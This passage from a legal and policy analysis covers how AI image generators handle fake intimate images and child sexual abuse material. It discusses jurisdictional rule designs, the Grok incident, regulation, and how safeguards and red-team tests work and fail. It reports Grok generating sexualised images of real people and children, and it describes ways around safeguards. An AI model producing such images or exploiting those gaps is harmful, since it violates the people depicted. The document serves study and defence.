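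OpenAI's 2025 text allows the model to tell users neutrally that what they want is illegal and what the consequences could be, without shaming them for asking. If local law makes the model leave out something that OpenAI's own rules permit, the model must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. That requirement is also useful for intimate images, because it lets users know whether the law or a company's choice stopped them.

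A clear request for sexual images of children calls for a different message, one that does not suggest a milder version of the picture. In November 2026, OpenAI announced interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people towards help, in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. ChatGPT may warn users who seek CSAM or suspend them temporarily, and repeated violations may lead to permanent removal, according to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026). Linking to a confidential helpline takes the provider almost no effort, and some people who make these requests may want to stop.

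Users also need a way to challenge a mistaken refusal. For most, a button that sends the request for review is enough. If a human reviewer agrees that the request was lawful, the provider can add it to the paired tests and correct the rule. Reviewers should not make the image to check whether it would have been acceptable, because in England that could be the same offence the refusal prevented.

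## Choosing between one global rule and local rules

The rules drafted above treat every user alike, but creation offences differ between countries, and sometimes between states of the same country. A global provider can handle this in three ways. It can apply the strictest law found in any jurisdiction to every user. It can work out where each user is and follow the law there. Or it can refuse some content worldwide and add further refusals only where local law requires them.

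### The three designs compared

The strictest-law design requires a provider to combine the prohibitions of many laws, because no single law is strictest in every respect. South Korea's adult offence covers voices, Canada's child offence covers written stories, and Minnesota's nudification law apparently covers pictures that the person shown agreed to. The provider could allow a request only if it was legal everywhere, so any one legislature could restrict users worldwide. If 1% of a provider's users live in the place with the strictest rule on some subject, and demand is the same everywhere, the provider refuses 99 requests elsewhere for each one that the law requires it to refuse.

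Following local law avoids that, but the provider has to know where its users are, and under a creation offence it has no time to correct a mistake.

A worldwide minimum limits the damage when a service is wrong about a user's location. Editing a photograph to undress a colleague is a crime in Melbourne but not in Canada. If the service refuses these requests everywhere, it will refuse a user in Melbourne even if they appear to be in Canada.

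| | Strictest law everywhere | Each user's local law | Worldwide minimum with local additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal exposure | Lowest, if the provider keeps track of every law | Highest; one wrong location can mean a completed offence | Low for the shared core; wrong locations affect only the additions |
| Ease of evasion | Hiding one's location gains nothing | Hiding it unlocks anything legal elsewhere | Hiding it unlocks only what the additions forbid |
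| Fairness to users | Everyone lives under foreign laws | Users get what their own law allows | Everyone loses the core content; some lose a little more |
| Engineering cost | One product, but constant legal monitoring | Separate rules and tests for every jurisdiction | One main set of rules and a few variants |

### Why location is not a clean test

A website normally estimates location from the user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The estimate is fairly reliable for countries and less so for American or Australian states. A virtual private network (VPN) replaces the address with one from another location, and many people use VPNs for work or privacy. A phone roaming abroad often appears to be in its home country. A payment card shows where someone usually lives, but they may be somewhere else when they use the website.

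A user can be subject to another country's law as well as the law where they are, so knowing their exact location is not enough to determine which laws apply. Section 72 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 makes a UK national guilty in England and Wales of certain sexual offences committed abroad, including making an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child, even if the act is legal where they do it. If a British man living in Tokyo asks for a photorealistic sexual image of an invented child, Japan's child pornography law would not cover the picture. A service that follows local law might therefore make it, and the man would still have committed an offence under English law.

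Section 72 applies only to offences on a statutory list. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added section 66I, the offence of making or supplying tools for fake intimate images, to that list and extended its reach to companies and associations formed under UK law. A company registered in Leeds can therefore commit the offence by selling an undressing app only to customers in Brazil, even if it blocks British users. The extension does not cover foreign companies, but English courts can try a crime if a substantial part of it takes place in England, as the Court of Appeal held in *R v Sheppard and Whittle* (2010), a case about racist material on a Californian server. A foreign company that supplies its app to customers in England could well come within that principle.

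Section 9 of the German Criminal Code treats a crime as committed wherever the offender acted or the result occurred. An accomplice's crime also takes place where the main offence did, so an American provider that deliberately helps a user in Munich commit an offence can be liable under German law. If the developer is in Munich and the user is abroad, German law applies to the developer's part even if the user's conduct is legal where the user is. Section 7 covers other acts committed abroad by or against Germans, generally only if the act is also a crime where it happens. Section 6 drops that condition for distributing child abuse material, whoever does it and wherever they are, but not for possessing it.

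Article 2 of the EU's AI Act covers any provider that places a system on the EU market or puts it into service there, wherever the provider is based. It also covers foreign providers and deployers if the system's output is used in the EU. A recital narrows this to output *intended* for use there. On the narrower reading, a Texan provider that blocks European users would not come under the Act just because one customer emailed a picture to France. The block would protect the provider less if the provider knew that customers were making pictures for European websites.

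### What Grok produced and how researchers counted it

Grok is the best-documented test of local blocking. On 29 December 2025, X launched a feature that let users edit pictures with Grok. They could reply to a stranger's photograph with an instruction, and Grok would post the altered picture underneath.

The most-quoted count comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group sampled 20,000 of the about 4.6 million images Grok had made. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 (65%) as sexualised, which implies about three million in total. The count covered the 11 days to 8 January 2026, according to Holyrood, and 101 images in the sample were sexualised images of children, which scales up to roughly 23,000. If the sample was random, sampling error alone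 gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

The legal status of the images is a larger uncertainty. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the group did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, or determine whether anyone had consented. The figure of three million is therefore not a count of crimes. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the 23,000 as CSAM, but the group counted sexualised images that appeared to show children, and some of those may not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

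Other counts used different definitions and found a similar scale. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised imagery of women. Computer Weekly describes a study by the research group AI Forensics that drew on 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. The study found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

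### What X restricted, and where

X's owners at first answered press enquiries with "legacy media lies", according to PBS. On 9 January, X limited Grok image generation on the network to paying subscribers. A spokesperson for the British prime minister complained that this made unlawful images a premium service, according to Gizmodo.

On 14 January X's safety team announced two further measures, quoted by DW. The Grok account would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, for any user. X would also geoblock the generation of images of real people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire", refusing them only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". The Record found the overlap between the two measures confusing. The newsletter article *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* interprets them as a worldwide block on altered photographs, with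 an additional local block on newly generated images.

The local addition was hard to apply even on its own terms. Few laws make it a crime to create an ordinary bikini picture of an adult, and section 66E usually excludes such pictures. Section 66E was also not yet in force on 14 January, when it was still legal in England to create a fake nude of an adult, though not to share one. A block tied strictly to creation offences would not have covered England until 6 February.

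Reporters found gaps almost at once. On 15 January, Gizmodo asked Grok's separate website for a picture of Elon Musk in a bikini. The site produced it and would also remove the bikini. This was consistent with X's announcement, which covered only the Grok account and Grok inside X. On the same day, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter pictures on X through an edit button. The CCDH found that 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children it had identified were still publicly accessible on X.

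Problems continued for months. In June, *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Reuters found that Grok would sexualise people even when the user said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). A model that does this fails under any of the three designs.

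The failures that reporters documented were gaps between products or in the refusals themselves. None depended on anyone disguising their location, so they are weak evidence about how well geoblocking resists evasion. But they show that a location rule has no effect on any route into the model that it doesn't cover.

### A block for one American state

Minnesota provided a cleaner test in August 2026, when its nudification law took effect. *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (MPR News, 2026) reports that xAI told the court it would suspend features for users in the state. The company then disabled nudification there and reported moderating over 10% more image-editing prompts from Minnesotans, according to *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026).

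xAI's terms already banned nudifying real people everywhere, so it is odd that there was anything left to disable. Part of the explanation may be that the law covers more than the terms do, including the inner thigh and apparently consensual images. xAI's figure does not show how many of the additional blocked requests were harmless.

The engineering seems to have been manageable. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) cites xAI's evidence that it can switch off the feature selectively. The possible fines were much larger than any plausible engineering cost. xAI calculated that 100,000 unlawful images, at $500,000 per violation, would cost a company $50 billion, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026).

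After an earlier setback for xAI, the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold on 2 October while the case continues, MPR News reported in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). A provider that had added a rule only for Minnesota could now remove it. A provider that applied the strictest law everywhere would have changed its product worldwide in August and then had to decide in October whether to change it back.

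### How regulators and claimants responded

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it four days to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom's powers had much the same gap as X's block. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act covers material that users share with each other, material they find through search, and services that publish pornography. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation into X and xAI.

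In October Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content, after X fixed a fault that had let unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as open, with no provisional finding against the company. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Parliament and ministers moved faster than the regulator. According to Wiggin, the creation offence came into force in February because of the Grok controversy. The Crime and Policing Act then gave ministers power to extend the Online Safety Act to AI services, including chatbots (Osborne Clarke, *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime*, 2026).

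The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. It had not reached a decision by early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". French prosecutors are pursuing the separate criminal investigation described earlier.

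Even a decision against X would leave many services unaffected. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, including about one in six of the women. Only eight had manipulated images live on a site, while others appeared on pages that linked their portraits to an undressing app. The researchers conclude that most of the harm comes from small, often offshore sites, which the EU's strictest duties do not cover.

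In the United States, California opened an investigation on the day of X's January announcement. A group of women brought a proposed class action there, and a judge refused to make them reveal their names, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that the court later declined to pause the case or move it to Texas. According to Minnesota's brief, five children and two Arkansas families have also sued, and SpaceX, which is now responsible for Grok, has set aside over half a billion dollars for potential losses from such claims.

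On 23 November Virginia and Oregon filed the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). Both states accuse the companies of misleading consumers about safeguards. Oregon also claims that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Neither claim depends on whether the user committed a creation offence, so a provider that considers only those offences will underestimate its legal exposure.

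Asian governments acted most abruptly. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* reports that India sent X a formal notice demanding action, while Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Both blocks came before X's announcement of 14 January. A block punishes every user for the misuse of some, but these put immediate pressure on the company, whereas neither Ofcom nor the Commission had reached a decision eleven months later.

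### Laws that many people reject

The strictest-law design looks much worse when applied to other laws on images than it does in the Grok case, where few people would miss the pictures. Section 295-C of Pakistan's Penal Code punishes defiling the name of the Prophet Muhammad, including by "visible representation", with death or life imprisonment. Its wording does not expressly require that anyone else see the picture. A provider that applied this law worldwide would refuse to draw a satirical cartoon of Muhammad for a student in Denmark. It might also refuse to restore a medieval Persian miniature, since a filter cannot predict what a Pakistani court would consider defiling.

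Russia bans "propaganda" of what it calls non-traditional sexual relations under Article 6.21 of its Code of Administrative Offences, and in 2022 extended the ban to material for adults. If an AI system followed the strictest country's law everywhere, two men in Spain could not get a romantic wedding portrait from it.

Democracies also pass contested laws. Minnesota's 2023 law on election deepfakes bans spreading AI-generated videos meant to influence an election. In February 2026 an appeals court left it in force because a state legislator had waited 16 months to seek an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The law restricts dissemination, but an image generator cannot detect whether or when a user will publish a parody. Applying the law at the moment of creation would therefore also ban jokes made in private.

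A law against sexual fakes can also affect satire. According to MPR News (2026), xAI's complaint against Minnesota's nudification law includes pictures of a scantily clad Donald Trump and of two politicians as sumo wrestlers. xAI's objection to the law's wording is fair, although these pictures are far from typical of what Grok's users requested in January.

### Deciding which laws to apply worldwide

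An identifiable victim is a good reason to apply a rule everywhere. If a man uses AI to make a nude image from a colleague's photograph, she suffers the same intrusion whether he is in London or Toronto. But this test is too narrow, because it misses sexual images of invented children, and too broad, because it covers satire of politicians, who are identifiable and may feel hurt. A better test is whether the picture appropriates someone's body for a sexual purpose.

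Agreement between states can fill part of the gap. Most countries have joined the UN's 2000 protocol on the sale of children and child pornography, which requires them to criminalise producing child pornography. But they disagree about sexual depictions of invented children, and for sexual images of adults, they agree mainly on criminalising sharing without consent. The number of states with a law is also a poor guide to whether the law is just, because for much of the twentieth century a count would have favoured laws against homosexuality.

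Human rights standards can exclude laws of that kind. Under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may restrict expression only by law and only where necessary for specific aims, such as protecting other people's rights. The UN Human Rights Committee said in 2011 that blasphemy laws are generally incompatible with the Covenant. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Bayev and Others v. Russia* (2017) that an earlier version of Russia's propaganda law violated freedom of expression. The Covenant's protection of privacy supports a rule against undressing people in images without their consent. These standards are unclear in borderline cases, and governments dispute them, so a provider still has to use judgement.

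The three tests work best together. A provider should refuse content worldwide if creating it sexually exploits a real person or sexualises a child, if human rights standards permit the restriction, and if the refusal places little burden on lawful users. Broad agreement between states supports a worldwide refusal but is not required. Both the absolute refusal and the conditional refusal drafted earlier meet these conditions.

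Local additions are for laws that are defensible but not widely shared. If Minnesota's law comes back into force, a service that makes nude portraits of verified, consenting adults could switch that feature off there and keep it elsewhere. English pornography law now covers depictions of strangulation between invented adults, so a service could block those only where that law applies.

Laws that fail the human rights test should never shape the worldwide rule. In a country with such a law, the provider can challenge it in court, withdraw the feature, or comply as narrowly as possible and tell users why. It should also be careful about which requests it logs, because although a record of a request for child abuse material can help protect a child, a record of a request for a blasphemous cartoon could contribute to the user's execution.

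What counts as intimate also varies between cultures. In November 2026 Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X over sexualised images that she says Grok posted of her. Some removed her hijab, according to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), and her complaint describes this as targeting her religious identity. A picture that only uncovered her hair would fall outside the English definition of an intimate state and Minnesota's definition of an intimate part. Developers could still make their models refuse to remove religious dress from photographs of real people, which would protect her with little burden on anyone else and would not require a new law.

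### The case for deferring to local law

The main objection to all this is that nobody elected the provider. Legislators hold hearings, listen to victims and critics, and answer to voters, while a policy team in California does none of that for Minnesotans or Malaysians. Judge Frank gave weight to this when he refused to suspend Minnesota's law, noting that the state had enacted it "democratically and nearly unanimously" and accepting its view that "curtailing user violations after harmful images are circulated is not enough" (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*). A company that decides for itself which laws to obey may also let its revenue influence the decision.

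Democratic approval has limits, and democracies recognise this by letting courts strike down popular laws. The US Justice Department supported xAI's challenge to Minnesota's law, and Klasfeld reports that civil liberties groups also thought some of the wording went too far. A majority can vote to silence a minority. Some of the harshest speech laws also come from governments that voters cannot remove.

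Deference to local law also supports adding local rules more strongly than it counts against a worldwide minimum. A law that bans a picture requires providers to refuse it, but a law that leaves the picture legal rarely entitles anyone to have a particular company make it. A provider that refuses a Canadian user's request for a fake nude image of a colleague therefore breaks no Canadian law and overrides no decision by Canada's Parliament about what companies must supply. This argument weakens as the worldwide minimum covers more content. If a few dominant providers refused all erotic images of invented adults, they would in practice take away something that many legislatures had chosen to leave legal.

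## Building the safeguards and testing them lawfully

After a provider writes its refusal rule and decides where the rule applies, it has to make the system follow it. Models misjudge some requests, so providers add other safeguards before and after the model.

### Cleaning the training data

Before training a model, developers can exclude websites known to host CSAM, compare the remaining files with hash lists of known abuse images, and use classifiers (programs that sort images into categories) to look for abuse images that aren't on those lists. Some developers also consider removing adult pornography, so that the model has less sexual content to combine with innocent pictures of children.

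Lists and classifiers miss some material, and it is unclear how much a developer must remove before a model can no longer depict something. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and the American child-protection organisation Thorn, investigated this in *Position* using harmless concepts. They trained small image models on photographs of blonde people and of people in glasses, but none of blonde people in glasses. When the training set contained 4,000 blonde people and 750 people in glasses, about 0.1% of the generated pictures combined the two features. With 1,000 people in glasses, 1.5% of the pictures did.

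The sharp increase suggests that partial cleaning works below some threshold. But in a second test, with black hair, the researchers deliberately steered the model towards the combination. This succeeded 27% of the time after training on 250 people in glasses, and 9% after training on only 64. A model that seldom combines two concepts without steering may therefore do so easily when someone tries to make it.

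The models were tiny by commercial standards, so these thresholds may not hold for larger ones. The experiment also doesn't show whether the thresholds depend on the number of pictures or on their share of the training set. The 64 people in glasses made up about 1.6% of this set, but 64 pictures would be a negligible share of a collection of five billion.

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Cretu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) used glasses as a stand-in for nudity. Kale and colleagues report that text-to-image models could still generate children wearing glasses after 94% of the images of children were removed.

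Data-cleaning failures can go unnoticed for years, until a model produces something it should be unable to make or someone audits the data, as happened with LAION-5B.

### Refusing the request

In refusal training, developers show a model examples of requests it should decline. Unlike a list of blocked words, a trained model can consider the whole conversation. It is less reliable with requests that differ from its examples, and Kale and colleagues warn that the prompts testers invent may not resemble what offenders write. When a model misjudges a request, it makes the picture without producing an error message, so the developer finds out only if a later safeguard catches the picture or somebody complains.

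A separate classifier can examine the prompt and any uploaded photograph before the generator runs. It can also compare uploads with hashes of known CSAM. Developers may obtain these hashes from organisations such as NCMEC, though they generally may not hold the images.

The classifier does not see the result, so it can miss an unlawful request that combines an ordinary sentence with an ordinary photograph. Mai and colleagues describe SafeGen-Bench, a benchmark that tests video generators with pairs in which the text and image are each harmless alone. Three of its ten categories (celebrities, privacy and sexual content) are relevant to fake intimate images. In a live service, this failure appears in the logs as a request that passed the prompt check and produced a picture that the output check blocked.

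### Checking the picture

An output check examines the image the model has produced. It can catch a nude that nobody explicitly asked for, or a supposed adult who looks 14. It may misjudge young-looking adults and unusual drawing styles. User reports can reveal images the check missed, and appeals can reveal images it wrongly blocked, so a provider that offers neither will learn about few of the check's mistakes.

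Measuring a safeguard's accuracy on CSAM is difficult because most developers cannot lawfully access the material. Kale and colleagues note that those with access lack a public benchmark.

They also suggest research into checks that run before a diffusion model finishes removing the noise. Stopping the process early could prevent a recognisable picture from existing, but the earlier the check runs, the less it has to examine. English law complicates this, because a nearly finished picture could already count as data that software can convert into an image.

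Suppose a service receives 10,000 unlawful requests a day. Refusal training misses 5% of them, the prompt check misses 5% of those that reach it, and the output check misses 10% of the resulting images. If the three safeguards' mistakes are unrelated, the generator makes 25 unlawful images a day, and two or three reach users. But if the prompt check misses exactly the requests that refusal training missed, the generator makes 500, and 50 reach users.

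Providers should count both the unlawful images they generate and those they deliver. If they report only deliveries, they can leave out hundreds of images that a good output check blocked but whose creation was already an offence.

### Whether a blocked image already counts

Suppose the output check blocks a fake nude of a colleague a fraction of a second after the model finishes it, and the server deletes the file. Section 66E doesn't require anyone to see the image, so on the wording of the Act the offence has probably already been committed. The user is still the most likely offender, and the output check is further evidence that the company did not intend the image to be made.

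The answer is probably the same under the 1978 Act for a photorealistic image of a child. Even if a court held that nobody had "made" a picture that existed for a moment and that no one saw, prosecutors could charge the user with an attempt.

The new law on testing supports the reading that an image can count as created before it leaves a company's computers. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) reproduces a government statement that testers could be prosecuted if they create illegal images during testing. Parliament then included section 66E and the offence of making indecent images of children among the offences for which ministers can give testers a defence. Testers would have little need for this defence otherwise. This does not settle who creates the image when a customer enters the prompt.

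A blocked image is evidence that the provider's earlier safeguards failed. Occasional failures are hard to avoid, but hundreds of blocked images a week from one feature could help prosecutors prove what the feature's manager knew.

### Monitoring accounts and correcting failures

Account monitoring can reveal patterns that single requests don't show, such as a user who keeps rewording a refused prompt or uploads photographs of 30 different women in an evening. It works poorly when people can use a service without an account or easily open a new one. Signs that it is failing include suspended users returning and investigators linking many illegal images to an account the provider never flagged.

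Totals across all accounts are useful too. *BODYBENCH* (2026) cites independent audits of the January incident on X, which found that over half of the image-editing requests involving people were attempts to undress them. A provider that tracked this share daily could see that a feature's main use had changed and switch the feature off.

Closing accounts works best when a few people do much of the harm. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, analysed 24,105 sexual fakes posted on one 4chan board over 41 days. Nearly 23% of requests received a response, and a small group of active makers added to the supply. However, most of the images came from open-source models, so often no provider could have suspended the maker.

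After someone reports an image, the provider first has to establish whether its model made it. Some models add watermarks, which are signals in the image that identify its source. A watermarked file on a seized device can also help the police show that the owner generated the image rather than downloaded it, according to Mai and colleagues. Offenders try to remove watermarks, so a missing one does not prove that the image came from elsewhere.

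The provider also has to fix the cause. Blocking the exact prompt is quick but stops very little. Further refusal training covers more requests but takes longer. Developers can try to erase a concept from the model, but current methods cannot guarantee that it is gone. Retraining without the harmful data is more reliable, but it can be prohibitively expensive, and the model can still combine innocent concepts into illegal content.

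To test a correction, an engineer should enter the reported prompt again with only the refusal layer running and check whether it declines. If the generator is also running and the correction has failed, the test makes another illegal image.

### Reporting and preserving illegal material

Section 2258A of the US federal criminal code requires online providers to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC's CyberTipline once they have actual knowledge of it, but doesn't require them to search for it. Kale and colleagues treat both AI developers and platforms that host AI tools as having reporting and retention duties. Since a 2024 amendment, a provider must preserve what it reports for a year, so immediately deleting everything the output check blocks could breach US law.

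The duty and the provider's liability for possession both depend on what the provider knows. Federal law punishes knowing possession, so a company does not become guilty just because a user's illegal file sits unnoticed on its server. That changes once an employee opens the file or receives a credible report about it. An automated flag that nobody has reviewed is harder to classify, because *Bouck* left open the question about software and knowledge. A company can't protect itself by telling staff not to look, because American courts can treat deliberate avoidance of an obvious fact as knowledge.

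A cautious provider would act at once on a high-confidence flag. It would lock the file, let a small trained team confirm what it is, report it, and keep only the copy the law requires. In England, preserving evidence for a report should normally count as a legitimate reason for possession, but the provider should still confirm this with a lawyer before moving American evidence to a British server.

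NCMEC received more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material connected with child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2025, compared with 7,000 across 2023 and 2024, according to Kale and colleagues. These figures count reports, not newly generated images, and the increase probably reflects changes in who reports and how they label reports, as well as more abuse.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove fake intimate images of adults within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements.

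New British rules also apply mainly after users share content. Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that Ofcom will require large platforms to look for previously unseen CSAM in material that users share publicly. All platforms that host user-shared content will have to permanently ban adults they discover sharing CSAM or grooming children, with some exceptions, such as for victims. The rules will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. They will not require a service to check pictures that users generate and keep private.

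### What published tests have measured

The 70% compliance rate for 155 face-swap services mentioned earlier comes from a 2026 audit by Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, which Mai and colleagues summarise. The other 30% had some kind of guardrail that led to a refusal.

The audit counted each service once, so an obscure website had the same weight as an app with millions of customers. If the services were a random sample, sampling error alone would give a range of about 63% to 77%. The result also doesn't measure how often the leading general-purpose models refuse.

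Developers of those models publish little about such tests. Kale and colleagues checked the public model cards, documents that describe a model's uses and risks, of 14 widely used image and video generators. Nine had a card, and five, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, did not. Only the cards for OpenAI's Sora and Sora 2 reported evaluations concerning children and CSAM. The card for DALL·E 3 covered explicit content but not children. A company may have safeguards that it does not describe, so the audit measures disclosure rather than safety. Still, people outside these companies have very little information for comparing their refusals.

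The studies of Grok described earlier mostly examined pictures it had already made. A refused request produces no picture, so counts of harmful pictures cannot show what share of unlawful requests Grok refused.

### When a successful test is a crime

Companies usually test safeguards by red-teaming, in which testers try to make them fail. If a tester asks an image model for CSAM and the safeguards fail, the tester has found a serious fault but may also have committed a serious crime, because a good motive is not a general defence to making such an image.

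In November 2025 the UK Home Office explained in the *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* that existing law either blocked companies from testing for CSAM, extreme pornography and NCII or exposed them to significant legal risk. Developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards had failed or whether a fix had worked. Kale and colleagues found that some developers test with harmless substitutes and others avoid such testing entirely.

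Organisations with legal access to CSAM can't easily do this work for developers. Kale and colleagues, writing from a mainly American perspective, say that hotlines such as NCMEC are allowed to hold CSAM but not to generate it, so they can't test a generator directly. Law enforcement agencies are allowed to do both, but they may lack the money or the technical skill.

### The UK testing defence

Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows ministers to create a defence for testers they have authorised. The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but the defence requires regulations approved by both Houses of Parliament. In November, Mai and colleagues described the scheme as not yet operational. Until ministers make the regulations and authorise a company, its testers have no protection under section 111.

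The UK government says ministers will be able to authorise AI developers, charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, and staff in government departments to carry out this testing. Parliament will not vote on individual authorisations. The regulations can set conditions and fees, and can make it an offence, punishable by a fine, for testers to break the conditions. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) describes plans for a group that will protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and support researchers' wellbeing. That support matters because people who see such images for work can develop post-traumatic stress disorder.

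The defence can cover tests of whether a technology could produce prohibited material and investigations into whether someone made or adapted it for that purpose. The government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that an approved organisation could also possess a CSA image-generator to find out what it can do. The defence also covers activities "in connection with" testing. It is less clear whether that includes using illegal test images to train a better filter, so a developer that plans to do this should ask for it to be mentioned in the authorisation.

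The list of offences includes making and possessing indecent images of children, possessing prohibited drawings, and creating or requesting fake intimate images of adults. It does not include the section 66I offence of making or supplying a tool for fake intimate images. If an authorised tester adapts a general model into an undressing tool to measure how hard that is, the testing defence could cover the pictures the tool makes, but the tester would need a different defence for making the tool. The Act allows ministers to close this gap by amending the list.

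A British defence also has no effect on foreign law. An authorised team in London that runs its tests on a server in Virginia may still break American law.

### Testing in the EU and the United States

The EU's nudification ban requires providers to show that their safeguards work. Under Recital 13 of the regulation, the ban on CSAM systems should not prevent legitimate red-teaming to assess compliance, where national law provides a "without right" defence. The phrase comes from Directive 2011/93/EU, which requires member states to punish certain acts only if committed without right.

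The recital therefore relies on each country's own criminal law. A tester in a member state with a suitable defence can rely on that defence without breaching the AI Act, but the recital gives no protection from prosecution in a state without one. A company with offices in several member states should find out where testing is lawful before choosing which office will do it.

According to Mai and colleagues, neither federal nor state law in the United States has a testing exemption comparable to the British one. Kale and colleagues want policymakers to create a secure route for vetted institutions to evaluate models, but acknowledge that it would need careful rules to prevent leaks and misuse. For now, a company has to infer whether its model can make CSAM by using tests that don't produce any.

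### Lawful substitutes

The table lists tests that avoid making illegal images, if the provider designs them carefully.

| Test | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Send text requests to the refusal layer with the generator disconnected | How often the system declines | What the generator would have drawn |
| Ask for nude edits of adult testers who have agreed | Whether the service undresses real people | How it treats celebrities and children |
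| Ask for combinations of harmless concepts | Whether the model can join things it learned separately | Whether it joins sexual content and children as easily |
| Have a hotline run the output classifier on real CSAM | How much known material the classifier detects | Whether the generator can make such material |

Text-only tests are easy enough to run on every new version of a model. A tester who has disconnected the generator knows that no image can result, so it would be hard to prove that they intended to make one. But requesting a fake nude can itself be an offence in England, so testers should use invented names or the names of colleagues who have agreed. They should also keep prompts about children short and free of explicit detail, since some countries treat sexual writing about children as abuse material.

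For images of adults, tests with consenting people can closely resemble real misuse. A model can't tell from a photograph whether the person in it agreed, so it will probably respond to a consenting tester's photograph much as it would to a victim's. The testers should clearly be adults, and they should approve both the requests and the pictures in advance. Even with their consent, the test may be illegal under a law such as Minnesota's.

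Developers can't use that method for CSAM because a child's consent is legally irrelevant. Hotlines can give organisations that build detection tools secure access to real material, so a developer can at least have its output classifier tested on it. Another option, mainly for platforms that accept uploaded models, is to screen a model's weights without generating anything.

### What stand-ins miss

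A model that fails to combine blonde hair and glasses might still combine children and sexual content, or the reverse. Mai and colleagues suggest two reasons why tests with such stand-ins may mislead. A model may represent the harmless concept differently from the illegal one, and offenders may customise models in ways the test did not imitate. A provider that sees only the stand-in results can't tell whether they overstate or understate the model's ability to produce illegal content.

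A test can also use the wrong kind of edit. Researchers have tried to protect photographs by adding tiny changes that disrupt editing software, but a protection that works against other edits may fail against nudification, which replaces the body while keeping the face and surroundings. *BODYBENCH* tests these protections specifically against nudification.

Safeguards can also interact. Mai and colleagues cite research in which a model that seemed to have lost the ability to produce nudity regained it when used for a different editing function. Providers should therefore repeat their tests on each feature and on the complete product.

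If a model refuses all 300 of a random set of unlawful requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. (The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests.) At that rate, a service that receives 10,000 unlawful requests a day would fail to refuse about 100 of them. Reducing that upper limit to one a day would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. These calculations hold only if the test requests resemble those that users send.

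An authorised body could best establish which stand-ins are reliable by repeating the same tests on prohibited material and comparing the results. Mai and colleagues propose using section 111 for this once it operates. The body should publish its general findings but not the methods that defeated a safeguard. The software industry's usual practice of reporting security flaws privately and waiting for a fix before publishing works badly here because many of the companies concerned profit from the abuse.

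### The evidence file

The "all reasonable steps" defence in England and the EU's test of "reasonable and adequate" safeguards both depend on what a provider can prove. A useful file would contain:

- the refusal rule and each later version, with dates and the reasons for changes;
- the safeguards in use on each date, and those the company rejected, with its reasons;
- the design of every test, including the model version, number and type of requests, and any stand-ins;
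- results for both unlawful requests missed and lawful requests refused;
- weekly counts of unlawful images generated and delivered;
- complaints, the time taken to correct each fault, and the retest that followed;
- reports to NCMEC or the police, and decisions to suspend accounts;
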